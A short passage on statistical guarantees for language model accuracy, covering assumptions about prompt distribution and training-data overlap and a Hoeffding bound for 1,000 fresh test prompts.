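It also holds only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The proof assumes that the original model was fixed before the training prompts were drawn, which is false if the model's earlier training data included some of the same public problems.

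Fresh test prompts give a simpler guarantee for a model of any size. By Hoeffding's inequality, accuracy on 1,000 random prompts overstates the true accuracy by more than 3.9 points at most 5% of the time. The prompts can come from the setting where people will use the model, even if it differs from training. The guarantee holds only if nobody used the prompts to choose the model, so it doesn't apply to the 1,000 prompts that Khatri and colleagues used to compare recipes.
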